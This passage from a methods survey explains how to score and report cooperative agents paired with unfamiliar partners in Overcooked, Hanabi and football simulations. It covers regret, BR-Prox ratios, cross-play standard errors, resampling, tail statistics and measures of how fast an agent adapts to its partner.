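Regret is measured in points, so a regret of 60 in Overcooked means that the team served three fewer soups than it could have. Averaged over partners, regret ranks agents exactly as the mean return does. *ROTATE* points out that the best response's return doesn't depend on the tested agent, so mean regret is a fixed number minus the mean return. Regret is more informative for individual pairings, where it shows how many points a better agent could gain.

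The third option is to scale by the range of scores on a layout:

$$\frac{J(\pi, p) - J_{\min}}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

where $J_{\min}$ and $J_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores possible there. This stops a high-scoring layout from dominating an average. For example, dividing each kitchen's mean by the highest ceiling that *ROTATE* reports for it gives FCP an average of 0.39 and Minimax Return 0.36, which reverses their order. In Hanabi the highest score is 25 by the rules, but Overcooked has no known maximum, so an evaluator has to use the best score anyone has achieved.

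Dividing scores by a layout's range doesn't correct for weak partners, because the divisor is the same for every partner. *ConventionPlay* deals with this by adding a reference line to its plots, which shows the average of the best scores achievable with each test partner. The line is below 100% of the range because many of these partners have limited abilities.

Researchers who put scores on a common scale still have to choose which layouts to include. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published results from a StarCraft benchmark. Across all 14 maps, the method QMIX did better than another method, VDN. On a subset of six maps, a typical number for papers at the time, the two performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

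### An example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose agents X and Y each play with two partners in the same kitchen. Partner 1 is weak, and the best response to it earns only 100. Partner 2 is strong, and the best response to it earns 240, the highest score possible in that kitchen.

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the best response | 100 | 240 | 170 |
| Return of X | 80 | 120 | **100** |
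| Return of Y | 40 | 180 | **110** |
| Ratio for X | 0.80 | 0.50 | **0.65** |
| Ratio for Y | 0.40 | 0.75 | **0.575** |
| Regret of X | 20 | 120 | 70 |
| Regret of Y | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| X as a share of the layout's range | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Y as a share of the layout's range | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

Y leads on mean return, mean regret and share of the range. X leads on the mean ratio.

Replacing Y with X gains two soups per episode with partner 1 and loses three with partner 2. The raw mean counts every soup equally, so the change lowers it. The mean ratio counts a soup with partner 1 as 0.20 and a soup with partner 2 as 0.083, so the change raises it, because the gain of 0.40 is larger than the loss of 0.25.

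The raw mean shows which agent would produce more in total if the two partners were equally common, so a restaurant owner who cares only about the number of soups should choose Y. The mean ratio shows which agent comes closer, on average, to the best achievable score with each partner. It is the better measure if the partners are people who each want a good assistant, since a slow cook's experience then matters as much as a fast cook's. It's also closer to what researchers mean when they ask how well a method handles unfamiliar partners.

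Y's regret is 60 points with each partner, which is three fifths of the best achievable score with partner 1 but only a quarter of the best achievable score with partner 2.

### ZSC-Eval's benchmark

The original ZSC-Eval benchmark, now mainly of historical interest, compared seven training methods on nine Overcooked layouts. Wang and colleagues tested each agent with 20 or 30 partners for 50 episodes each, and repeated this with five seeds. They trained the population-based methods with practice populations of three sizes. HSP came first in 48% of the resulting BR-Prox rankings and MEP in 30%, while plain self-play came last in 81%.

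They split the test partners at the median self-play return and found that the methods had lower BR-Prox ratios with the stronger half. A strong partner can raise the raw score even if the agent plays badly with it, so raw means could easily have hidden this weakness. Training with a larger population also helped less with strong partners than with weaker ones.

In the football results, the ratio hardly changed the ranking. Three attackers tried to score against a defender and a goalkeeper in Google Research Football, a simulated football game.

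| Method | BR-Prox (95% confidence interval) | Goals per episode |
|---|---|---|
| TrajeDi | 0.81 (0.75–0.89) | 0.40 |
| HSP | 0.80 (0.72–0.88) | 0.40 |
| FCP | 0.78 (0.72–0.85) | 0.38 |
| MEP | 0.78 (0.71–0.85) | 0.38 |
| COLE | 0.75 (0.69–0.84) | 0.36 |
| E3T | 0.66 (0.59–0.74) | 0.31 |
| Self-play | 0.20 (0.14–0.24) | 0.09 |

The intervals of the top five overlap so much that their order means little, but the ratios help with interpreting the goal counts. A team that scores in two episodes out of five did about 80% as well as the trained best responses, so it is stronger than its goal count alone suggests.

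### Agreement with human play

ZSC-Eval's ranking of five methods matched the human ranking exactly in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, people did best with MEP, then FCP, HSP, COLE and self-play, and ZSC-Eval swapped only FCP and HSP. Self-play partners gave a more accurate ranking in Coordination Ring, where the correlation was 0.70, than in Counter Circuit.

These results are evidence more about the choice of partners than about the ratio, because Wang and colleagues compared different sets of partners rather than different ways of scoring the same set. Nobody can train a best response to each human participant, so the human ranking had to come from unscaled scores.

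In a later study, *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) found much weaker agreement. They chose partners using ZSC-Eval's method and reported both raw returns and BR-Prox. Their agent, also called CooT, adapts by consulting a record of its recent episodes with a partner. They also had 36 people play eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents in Coordination Ring.

| Agent | BR-Prox with artificial partners | Mean return with artificial partners | Mean return with people |
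|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 0.49 | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 0.47 | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 0.47 | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.31 | 26.2 | 51.0 |

HSP had the highest ratio with artificial partners and the lowest score with people. Its lead over MEP and CooT was well within the variation between seeds, so those three are best treated as tied. Behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded best responses, was clearly the worst with artificial partners but outscored HSP with people, and this is harder to attribute to variation between seeds. Raw returns show the same pattern, so the scaling didn't cause it, and the artificial partners probably differed from people in some way that mattered. Good agreement in two kitchens in the original study therefore doesn't justify skipping human tests.

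### What later studies gained from the ratio

In *CooT*, BR-Prox and raw returns ranked the eight tested methods in almost the same order when averaged over five layouts. BR-Prox was more useful for comparing one agent's results across layouts. CooT earned 129 in Asymmetric Advantages and 102 in Bothway Coordination, where both cooks can reach onions and pots but only one side has plates and the serving counter. Its BR-Prox ratios were 0.62 in Asymmetric Advantages and 0.96 in Bothway Coordination, so it had a lot left to gain in the first layout, despite its higher raw score there, and almost nothing in the second.

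*ROTATE* reports raw means, normalised means and the lowest normalised return with any partner. By all three measures, its method led on five of six tasks and Minimax Return led on the sixth, Asymmetric Advantages. This agreement is stronger evidence than any one measure, since the result doesn't depend on how heavily the evaluator weights weak partners.

### Best responses that are too weak

Finding the true best response is usually intractable, so evaluators approximate it with reinforcement learning. If training stops at a mediocre policy, the denominator is too low, which makes the ratio too high.

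Suppose the trained best response to partner 2 in the earlier example earned 150 instead of 240. Y's return of 180 would then give a ratio of 1.2, and X's ratio would rise to 0.8. Both agents would have a mean ratio of 0.8, so X would lose its lead. Y's ratio above 1 shows that 150 is not the best achievable score, but if both agents had scored below 150, no one would have noticed the error.

To estimate the best achievable return with each test partner, *JaxAHT* trained a best response to each one, then tried every best response with every partner and kept the highest return. The tested agents still sometimes beat these estimates. *JaxAHT* suggests that agents trained with many partners learn general skills that transfer, while a best response has to learn everything from one partner, who may be hard to learn with.

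Their remedy, which *ROTATE* also uses, is to raise the estimate whenever any policy exceeds it. In the example, the denominator for partner 2 would rise from 150 to 180. Y's mean ratio would become 0.70 and X's 0.73, which would restore the correct order, although both ratios would still be too high.

Raising the estimate for a partner lowers the ratio of every other agent tested with that partner, so ratios from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominators. The highest of many measured means tends to be too high, because it may come from a lucky set of episodes. Running new episodes with the winning policy would correct this. *ROTATE* publishes its estimate for every partner, so a reader can convert its ratios back to points or update them when someone finds a better response.

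A good estimate of the best achievable score also takes more computing. *JaxAHT* spent 10 million training steps on each best response. At that rate, 12 partners would need 120 million steps. The same study used a quarter of that to train an agent with a ready-made set of partners on its easier tasks. ZSC-Eval avoids some of this work because it trains each partner together with a best response, and the best responses from *JaxAHT* are available for reuse. Larger teams need more computing because each combination of partners has its own best response. Wang and colleagues had 168 combinations in the football test.

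### A ratio of 1 may be out of reach

The best response to a partner is suited to that partner from the first step, but a tested agent has to find out whom it is playing with, and sometimes it can't do so in time. *ROTATE* describes a one-step task in which two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they choose different ones. One partner always fetches the first object and another always fetches the second. The best response to each partner always succeeds, but an agent that doesn't know which partner it has can't always succeed with both. If it fetches the first object with probability $p$, its ratios with the two partners are $1-p$ and $p$, so its mean ratio is 0.5 for any $p$.

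In longer tasks the agent can learn from its partner's behaviour, so the unavoidable loss is smaller. But a BR-Prox of 0.8 doesn't always mean that a better agent could gain the remaining 0.2.

### Small and negative denominators

Ratios become unstable when even the best response earns very little. Suppose a partner's best response serves one soup every ten episodes, for a mean return of 2. An agent that happens to serve one soup across five test episodes has a mean of 4 and a ratio of 2. If it had served none, its ratio would be 0. That single soup would change an ordinary mean over ten partners by 0.2.

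If the best response earns nothing, the ratio is undefined, and *CooT* leaves such partners out. Partners whose best response earns very little need a similar rule, such as a minimum return for the best response. It's best to set the minimum before seeing any results and to report how many partners it removes, because removing partners changes the test. Another option is to divide the agent's total return over all partners by the total for their best responses. This prevents one tiny denominator from distorting the result, but it ranks agents exactly as the raw mean does. In the earlier example, it gives X 0.59 and Y 0.65.

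Negative returns, which are possible in OvercookedV2, can make the ratio misleading. If the best response earns −10 and the agent earns −20, the ratio is 2, even though the agent did worse. Regret still works and gives 10. An evaluator who wants a ratio can first subtract a fixed low score, such as the worst possible return, from both returns.

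## Reporting spread across pairings and uncertainty in the average

Even when every score is on a sensible scale, the average over several pairings can be a value that no pairing scored. Forkel and colleagues show this with a one-round game in which two players simultaneously choose one of three actions each, and the team earns the number in the corresponding cell of the payoff table.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
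|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that trains together can earn the maximum of 2 by always choosing action 1 or always choosing action 2. The rules favor neither action, so about half of training runs settle on each.

Two agents score 2 together if they share a convention and −2 if they don't. In a large population these pairings are equally common, so the average cross-play score is 0, which isn't a possible score in this game. Each agent plays its convention perfectly, and more training would change nothing, but an evaluator who saw only the average might think the agents were mediocre with everyone and needed more training. Agents that always chose action 3 would score 1 in every pairing.

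A real study has only a few agents, so chance affects the average too. If ten agents split evenly between the two conventions, the average over all pairs of different agents is −0.22. If eight of the ten happen to share a convention, it is 0.58.

### Spread and uncertainty

The standard deviation of the pairing scores measures how much pairings differ from one another. In a large population playing this game, it is 2, and training more agents won't reduce it. The standard error measures how far the reported average is likely to be from the average of an unlimited sample. For $n$ independent scores with standard deviation $s$, it is $s/\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks as the sample grows. Papers often print a number after "±", and readers need to know whether it is the standard deviation or the standard error.

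To reduce the standard error, an evaluator has to enlarge the right sample. Returns vary between episodes, between training seeds, between partners and between layouts. Suppose one agent plays $E$ episodes with each of $P$ partners on one layout. If $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the partners' true mean returns and $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of single episodes with the same partner, the standard error of the overall mean is

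$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{PE}}$$

For example, let $\sigma_p$ be 60 and $\sigma_e$ be 30. With 12 partners and ten episodes each, the standard error is 17.5. Running 40 episodes with each partner reduces it only to 17.4. Spreading the original 120 episodes over 24 partners reduces it to 12.5. An evaluator who treated the 120 episodes with 12 partners as independent would report 6.1, about a third of the correct value.

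The sources of variation to include in the uncertainty calculation depend on the claim. If an evaluator tests all five original Overcooked kitchens and makes a claim only about those five, the choice of kitchens adds no sampling error. Five is a very small sample, however, for a claim about kitchens in general. The same reasoning applies to partners.

The same problem arises in games between people when a pair plays repeatedly. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measured how much Hanabi players gain from conventions. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. In 425 games by 95 pairs, cards failed 26.16 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted.

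Treating each game as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 25.32 to 27.01. Treating each pair of players as the independent unit gives 24.05 to 28.28, which is two and a half times as wide. Fukushima and Puphal use the wider interval as their main result. They couldn't group games by pair in a second collection because it didn't identify the players, so its interval is probably too narrow.

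### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

Clashing conventions are only one reason some pairings fail. Gessler and colleagues investigated another reason in the original Overcooked kitchens. For each layout, they trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten more by self-play from varied start states. They then ran every pairing within each group for 500 episodes.

The start states came from the agents' own games. In each of ten rounds, every pairing played some episodes, and the researchers saved every tenth state, such as one with a half-filled pot and two cooks in particular squares. Each agent then continued its self-play training, starting each episode from a randomly chosen saved state. Both groups had the same total amount of training, and no agent trained with another.

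| Layout | Ordinary, self-play | Ordinary, cross-play | Varied starts, self-play | Varied starts, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 ± 1 | 257 ± 2 | 259 | 255 ± 6 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 ± 1 | 278 ± 1 | 277 ± 1 | 276 ± 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 ± 8 | 96 ± 72 | 269 ± 44 | 198 ± 50 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 ± 1 | 138 ± 70 | 200 ± 2 | 193 ± 21 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 ± 14 | 59 ± 57 | 184 ± 15 | 140 ± 38 |

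The numbers after the "±" signs are standard deviations. The original caption is ambiguous about whether they describe single episodes or averages, but they must describe averages over many episodes. Returns come in multiples of 20, so single-episode returns with a mean of 278 would have a standard deviation of at least 5, whereas the table lists 1.

The ordinary agents' cross-play mean in Coordination Ring was 96, but individual pairings varied widely. Some matched the same agents' self-play scores of about 200 to 220, while many made only a few deliveries. In Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination, some pairings failed completely. Among agents trained from varied start states, no pairing failed completely in any of these three kitchens.

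Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the original failures came from unfamiliar situations. For example, when people left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, available agents from earlier research sometimes stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they could do every remaining step.

A variant of the cat-and-dog game separates the two explanations. Alice can press any of several buttons. Each button has a cat lamp and a dog lamp, and the correct one lights up automatically. She and Bob don't need a convention, because Bob can see the answer from the lamp whichever button she presses. But he fails with an unfamiliar Alice if he has learned only the lamps on his own partner's favourite button. When Gessler and colleagues trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he scored perfectly with every Alice.

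The Overcooked result supports their explanation because the agents in the second group still trained separately and could not agree on conventions. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so they have no hidden information to signal. But the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that were later paired with one another for testing. The agents had already met situations typical of their test partners, so they may cope less well with partners from outside the group.

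Coordination Ring also leaves some room for clashing strategies, and a gap of 71 points between self-play and cross-play remained after the new training. About half of the agents had found faster ways to work and scored around 300 in self-play, which raised the self-play standard deviation from 8 to 44. Because this larger spread came from some agents improving, reports should show the underlying scores beside the standard deviation.

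The explanation doesn't apply to every layout. In one OvercookedV2 layout, only one cook can see the recipe and must communicate it to the other. Varying the start states left the average cross-play score there about the same, at −16 compared with −12. It also helped little in layouts that require partners to adapt during play.

### The usual standard error is too small

Most cross-play studies average all the off-diagonal cells of the matrix and calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of these cells by the square root of the number of cells. The ten ordinary agents in Coordination Ring give 90 ordered pairings, so the standard error would be $72/\sqrt{90} \approx 7.6$.

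This formula assumes 90 independent scores, but each agent appears in 18 of the cells, so one bad training run can produce 18 low scores. Forkel and colleagues point out that the average of the matrix is still an unbiased estimate, but the usual standard error is not valid.

Their alternative uses each agent in only one pair. With $2m$ agents, an evaluator forms $m$ separate pairs and measures the cross-play score $X_j$ of each, averaged over both seatings. The estimates of the mean and its standard error are then

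$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} X_j, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(X_j - \hat{\mu})^2$$

Ten agents form only five independent pairs, so with a standard deviation of 72, the standard error is $72/\sqrt{5} \approx 32$, more than four times the usual figure. With so few pairs, a 95% interval also requires a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96. Around a mean of 96, the interval would run from about 7 to 185, compared with 81 to 111 under the usual formula.

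The larger figure is the standard error of an average over five pairs. The average of the whole matrix uses more information, so its true standard error can be lower. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that seating makes no difference and that the score of agents $i$ and $j$ is

$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + a_j + e_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is how well agent $i$ does with partners in general and $e_{ij}$ is how well these two particular agents fit together. If these terms are independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_e$, the average over all pairs of $n$ agents has the standard error

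$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

With ten agents and a total standard deviation of 72, the standard error depends on where the variation comes from. If it all comes from some agents being better than others, the standard error is 32, the same as with five independent pairs. If it all comes from how well particular agents fit together, the standard error is 10.7. An equal mixture of the two gives 24. The payoff game is an example of the second case, since neither convention is better than the other and the return depends only on whether the agents' conventions match. The usual standard error of 7.6 is too small in all of these cases.

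Independent pairs take a lot of training: five independent teams in five-player Hanabi would require 25 training runs of more than 100 hours each. Forkel and colleagues therefore used the usual formula in their main Hanabi table, which also kept it comparable with earlier papers. One cross-play score in the table, 15.45, has a stated standard error of 1.89, but it comes from four seeds, or two independent pairs, so the true standard error could be as high as 4.6. They used independent pairs in their plots, which include up to 48 seeds per setting for Overcooked.

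Resampling by seed is an alternative that needs no extra training and keeps the whole matrix. The evaluator takes these steps:

1. Draw ten agents at random from the original ten, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
2. Average the cross-play scores of all pairs in the draw, leaving out any pair that consists of the same agent twice, since that would be self-play.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

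When the draw includes a weak agent twice, its whole row and column count twice, so the interval reflects how many cells depend on one training run. If the partners come from a separate pool, the evaluator resamples the tested agents and the partners separately. But resampling can't make up for a tiny sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), a paper on evaluating single agents, found that intervals based on resampling three runs were too narrow.

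### When a few seeds are weak

Leaving out one agent at a time is a quick way to see how much an average depends on any single training run. Hu and colleagues trained 12 Hanabi agents with each of several methods. Removing the worst agent raised one method's average cross-play score from 15.32 to 18.28 and another's from 17.65 to 21.09. The stated errors were 0.65 and 0.69, so removing a single agent moved each average by roughly five times its error.

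These averages imply that each of the two removed agents scored only about half a point on average with the other eleven. The full matrix also showed that, in the first of these methods, agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with one another, while agents with more complicated networks had developed different strategies. This pattern would be more useful than the overall average to someone choosing a network design.

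Wolski and colleagues argue that in one of their setups, where three of the eight seeds were weak, those three would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings in a full matrix and could make the whole setup seem poor. But eight seeds form 28 pairs, and 18 of them (64%) include at least one weak seed. The expected share is also 64% if an evaluator instead divides the seeds at random into four independent pairs. In any one division, the share is 50% if two weak seeds are paired together and 75% if not.

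Independent pairs therefore don't correct the average for weak seeds, but they do give a valid standard error, which is the main reason Wolski and colleagues used them. Their broader advice to train enough seeds is sound. If three in eight training runs produce a weak agent, a study with three seeds has about a one in four chance of including no weak agent.

Deleting the weak seeds and reporting only the rest would be a mistake, because someone who trains one agent with this method would face the same three in eight chance of getting a weak one. For someone who can test several agents and keep the best, the average after selection is more relevant, provided the selection used different partners from the final test. Reporting the average both with and without the weak seeds serves both readers.

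### Statistics that show the spread

The table compares agents A and B from the earlier example with a new agent, E, which fails with only one of its four partners.

| | A | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns with the four partners | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 240, 240, 0, 0 | 160, 160, 160, 0 |
| Mean | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Median | 120 | 120 | 160 |
| Interquartile mean | 120 | 120 | 160 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 120 | 69 |
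| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Worst-quarter mean | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of partners above 100 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

The interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores, which reduces the influence of outlier seeds (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). This makes it useful for comparing training methods when an occasional run goes unusually well or badly.

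But the interquartile mean is a poor way to detect failed partnerships. For agent B, trimming removes one failure and one success, leaving returns of 0 and 240, so the result is still 120. For agent E, it removes the only failure and gives 160, which is higher than the mean. An evaluator can still use the interquartile mean to compare methods across seeds, but needs another statistic to show differences between partners.

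Quantiles show more of the distribution. The 25% quantile is the score that a quarter of pairings fall at or below. The worst-quarter mean goes further by averaging all the scores in that bottom quarter, so it also reflects how bad they are. Statisticians call this kind of tail average conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, recommends it for safety-critical tasks and defines it for a loss $L$, such as a delay:

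$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\rho}(L) = \mathbb{E}\left[L \mid L \geq q_{\rho}(L)\right]$$

where $q_\rho(L)$ is the $\rho$ quantile of the loss. A high loss is bad but a high return is good, so for returns the average runs over the lowest scores instead. With only 12 partners the worst quarter contains just three, so the estimate is rough.

The minimum shows whether the agent failed badly with any partner in the pool, but it depends strongly on the number of partners. If an agent fails with 5% of all possible partners, a random pool of 12 has a 46% chance of including at least one of them, and a pool of 30 has a 79% chance. Minimums from pools of different sizes are therefore not comparable. The lowest of several averages, like the highest, is partly due to luck, so it's worth checking with new episodes.

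A performance profile is a curve that shows, for every threshold, the share of pairings that score above it. A's profile is 100% at thresholds below 120 and zero from 120 up. B's is 50% from 0 to just below 240. The curves cross at 120, so A is better for someone who needs a score of at least 100 with every partner, and B is better for someone who values only scores above 200. If one agent's profile is never below another's, *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes this as stochastic dominance. The paper also uses resampling to put confidence bands around the curves.

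Some evaluators prefer a single number that penalises inconsistency. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, propose the lower confidence bound:

$$\mathrm{LCB}(\pi) = P_\pi - \alpha\,\sigma_\pi$$

where $P_\pi$ is the policy's average return, $\sigma_\pi$ measures the spread of its returns and $\alpha$ sets how heavily to penalise that spread. The name can mislead, because this isn't a confidence interval for the mean. It uses the spread itself, so running more episodes doesn't bring it closer to the mean. With $\alpha = 1$ and the standard deviation as the measure of spread, A scores 120, E scores 51 and B scores 0.

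Flageat and colleagues illustrate the idea with two robots that have the same average return. One cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%. The other cooks a decent breakfast every day, and many people would prefer it. To measure spread, however, the paper recommends the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median, because a few odd episodes hardly affect it.

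That is a disadvantage when the unusual episodes are the failures. If all the superb breakfasts score the same, the first robot's median absolute deviation is 0, and so is its interquartile range, the other robust measure they suggest. The penalty disappears, and the two robots tie. Agent E has the same problem in the table. The standard deviation and the worst-quarter mean avoid it. Flageat and colleagues ran their experiments on simulated walking robots, where returns vary more smoothly and identical returns are less likely.

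With few agents, it is best to publish the whole matrix so readers can calculate any of these statistics themselves. A matrix with hundreds of rows is hard to read, so a profile and a worst-quarter mean are more practical in the text, with the matrix available as data. None of these statistics can distinguish agent A from agents C and D in the earlier example, because all three earn 120 with every partner.

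### Comparing two agents

Testing two agents under the same conditions often compares them more precisely than their separate averages do. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and a self-play agent. Some decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each agent.

The average score was 15.75 (standard error 1.23) with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 (standard error 1.18) with the self-play agent. The comparison by deck is easier to interpret. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three, which would be unlikely if the two agents were equally good ($p = 0.004$). Hu and colleagues also reported that teams made a third mistake, which ends the game, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent.

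An evaluator can match partners in the same way, by calculating the difference between two agents' scores with each partner and then the standard error of the mean difference. If one agent scores about 20 points more than another with each of 12 partners, the difference is clear even if average scores range from 50 to 250 across partners and the two agents' separate confidence intervals overlap.

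### Reporting practice since 2022

Gorsane and colleagues found in their 2022 survey that a third of the 75 papers gave no measure of uncertainty. Many didn't report how many episodes they used for evaluation, and the number of training runs followed no clear standard. The survey proposed a protocol with these main steps:

- Train each method ten times on each task.
- Run 32 evaluation episodes after every 10,000 training steps.
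- Play 320 further episodes with the best joint policy found during training.
- Scale the returns on each task to between 0 and 1.
- Report the interquartile mean with 95% intervals from resampling the runs within each task, along with performance profiles and the probability that one method beats another.
- Publish the raw results.

The protocol was a clear improvement for teams that train together. Its results table has one row per training run and one column per task, so it doesn't record which partners were paired. An evaluator who entered the cells of a cross-play matrix into this table and resampled them one by one would repeat the standard-error mistake. The interquartile mean would also discard some of the failed pairings.

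*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on 29 papers from April to December 2022, found little progress. The share of papers describing their evaluation runs fell from 75% in 2021 to 63% in 2022. One in five of the new papers didn't name the statistic used to combine results, and the use of measures of spread had hardly changed. Most of the new papers probably appeared too soon after the protocol to have followed it, so the follow-up is weak evidence about the protocol's influence.

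Some work from 2026 is more careful. Wolski and colleagues used independent pairs, and Fukushima and Puphal grouped their human games by pair. *GARDEN* (2026), which introduced a method for designing rewards automatically, trained ten seeds for each reward in Overcooked and other games and reports the mean and standard error of the ten seed averages. Dividing by $\sqrt{10}$ is correct here because each seed contributes one score. The paper also notes that these seeds capture variation in training but not in the search for a reward, since each search ran only once. These examples don't show how common such care has become.

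The number of seeds still limits precision in practice. *CRAX* (2026), a single-agent benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over tasks, the relative width of its confidence interval fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, the width was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Cross-play studies may need about twice as many seeds for the same precision, because each independent score requires two agents.

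## Measuring how fast an agent adapts to its partner

Agents A and C from the first example both earn 120 points in 400 steps with every partner. A serves soup at a steady rate, while C serves none in the first 200 steps and six in the next 200, perhaps because it spent the first half working out what its partner was doing.

Suppose the best response to their partner earns 240 points in 400 steps, or 0.6 per step. The table shows the running totals and each agent's regret if every team keeps scoring at its latest rate.

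| Steps played | Best response | A | C | Regret of A | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| 400 | 240 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 800 | 480 | 240 | 360 | 240 | 120 |

C's regret stops growing at step 200, when it starts earning as much as the best response. A's regret keeps growing by 0.3 points per step throughout the game. A therefore scores better on tests shorter than 400 steps, and C scores better on longer ones.

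Researchers use very different episode lengths. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played only 200 steps with each agent. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used 2,400 steps instead of the usual 400 or 600, partly to compare how well agents adapt within an episode. A would beat C by 60 to 0 in a 200-step test but lose by 1,320 to 720 in a 2,400-step test. The best test length is the time the agent will spend with each partner in deployment.

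### What counts as adaptation

An agent adapts within an episode if it changes how it plays because of what its partner has done since the episode began. It can do this even if its weights stay fixed after training. Many agents are recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, so their actions can depend on everything the partner has done so far.

Other agents adapt between episodes. In *PECAN*, Lou, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained an Overcooked agent that classifies its partner's skill as low, medium or high. The agent updates this estimate at the start of each episode, using records of earlier play with the same partner. A test with one episode per partner would miss this ability. An agent can also continue its training with the new partner, which changes its weights and usually takes far more episodes.

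A third kind of agent follows a fixed policy that happens to suit many partners. For example, a cook who always fills the emptiest pot and serves whatever is ready will work well with most partners. This cook responds to the state of the kitchen, but would act the same way in that state with any partner. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that training with a varied population often produces such a generalist, because one compromise is easier to learn than several strategies and a way of choosing between them. If most partners need roughly the same thing, a good generalist may earn higher returns than an agent that spends half the episode working out who its partner is.

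"Adaptation" can mean many things, so *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025), recommends that evaluators state what changes, when it changes, what kind of adaptation they allow and what counts as success. For instance, an evaluator might write that the partner changes at step 300, the agent's weights stay fixed, and success means reaching 80% of the best response's rate.

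### Four measures

Let $r_s$ be the team's reward at step $s$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over many episodes with the same partner. The reward rate at step $t$ is the average reward per step over the previous $w$ steps:

$$\rho(t) = \frac{1}{w}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s=t-w}^{t-1} r_s\right]$$

Plotting this rate against $t$ gives an adaptation curve. A longer window makes the curve smoother but blurs the timing.

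Cumulative regret adds up the points lost to the best response so far:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s=0}^{t-1} \left(r^*_s - r_s\right)\right]$$

where $r^*_s$ is the reward that the best response earns at step $s$ with the same partner. The slope of this curve shows how far the team is behind at that moment, so a flat curve means the agent has caught up. The final value alone is no more informative than the return.

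The time to threshold is the first step at which the team reaches a set share $q$ of the best response's steady rate $\rho^*$ and stays there for $h$ further steps:

$$\tau_q = \min\left\{t : \rho(t') \geq q\,\rho^* \ \text{for all}\ t \leq t' \leq t+h\right\}$$

The second condition stops one lucky soup from counting as success. With $q = 0.8$ and a window of 50 steps, C starts working at full speed at step 200 but doesn't reach the threshold until step 240, because before then the window includes too much of its idle time. A never reaches the threshold, because its rate is half the best response's.

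The average number of steps an agent takes to reach a performance threshold is misleading when the agent never reaches it with some partners. Suppose one agent reaches the threshold after 50 steps with two of its 12 partners and never with the rest, and another reaches it after 150 steps with all 12. If the evaluator averages only the successes, the first agent looks three times as fast. It's better to report the share of partners with whom the agent has reached the threshold by each step.

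Recovery time applies the same idea after the evaluator replaces the partner in the middle of an episode, at step $t_0$:

$$\tau_{\text{rec}} = \min\left\{t \geq t_0 + w : \rho(t') \geq q\,\rho^*_{\text{new}} \ \text{for all}\ t \leq t' \leq t+h\right\} - t_0$$

The reference rate $\rho^*_{\text{new}}$ is the rate that the best response to the new partner achieves, because if the new partner is slower than the old one, even a perfect agent could never get back to the old rate. Starting the measurement at $t_0 + w$ keeps soups served with the old partner out of the window, but the measure then can't detect a recovery faster than $w$ steps.

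All four measures are most informative when calculated separately for each partner. Suppose an agent jumps from zero to full speed at step 100 with half its partners and at step 300 with the other half. Between those steps, the average curve sits at half speed, which looks like gradual improvement even though no team ever worked at half speed.

### Other reasons for a rising curve

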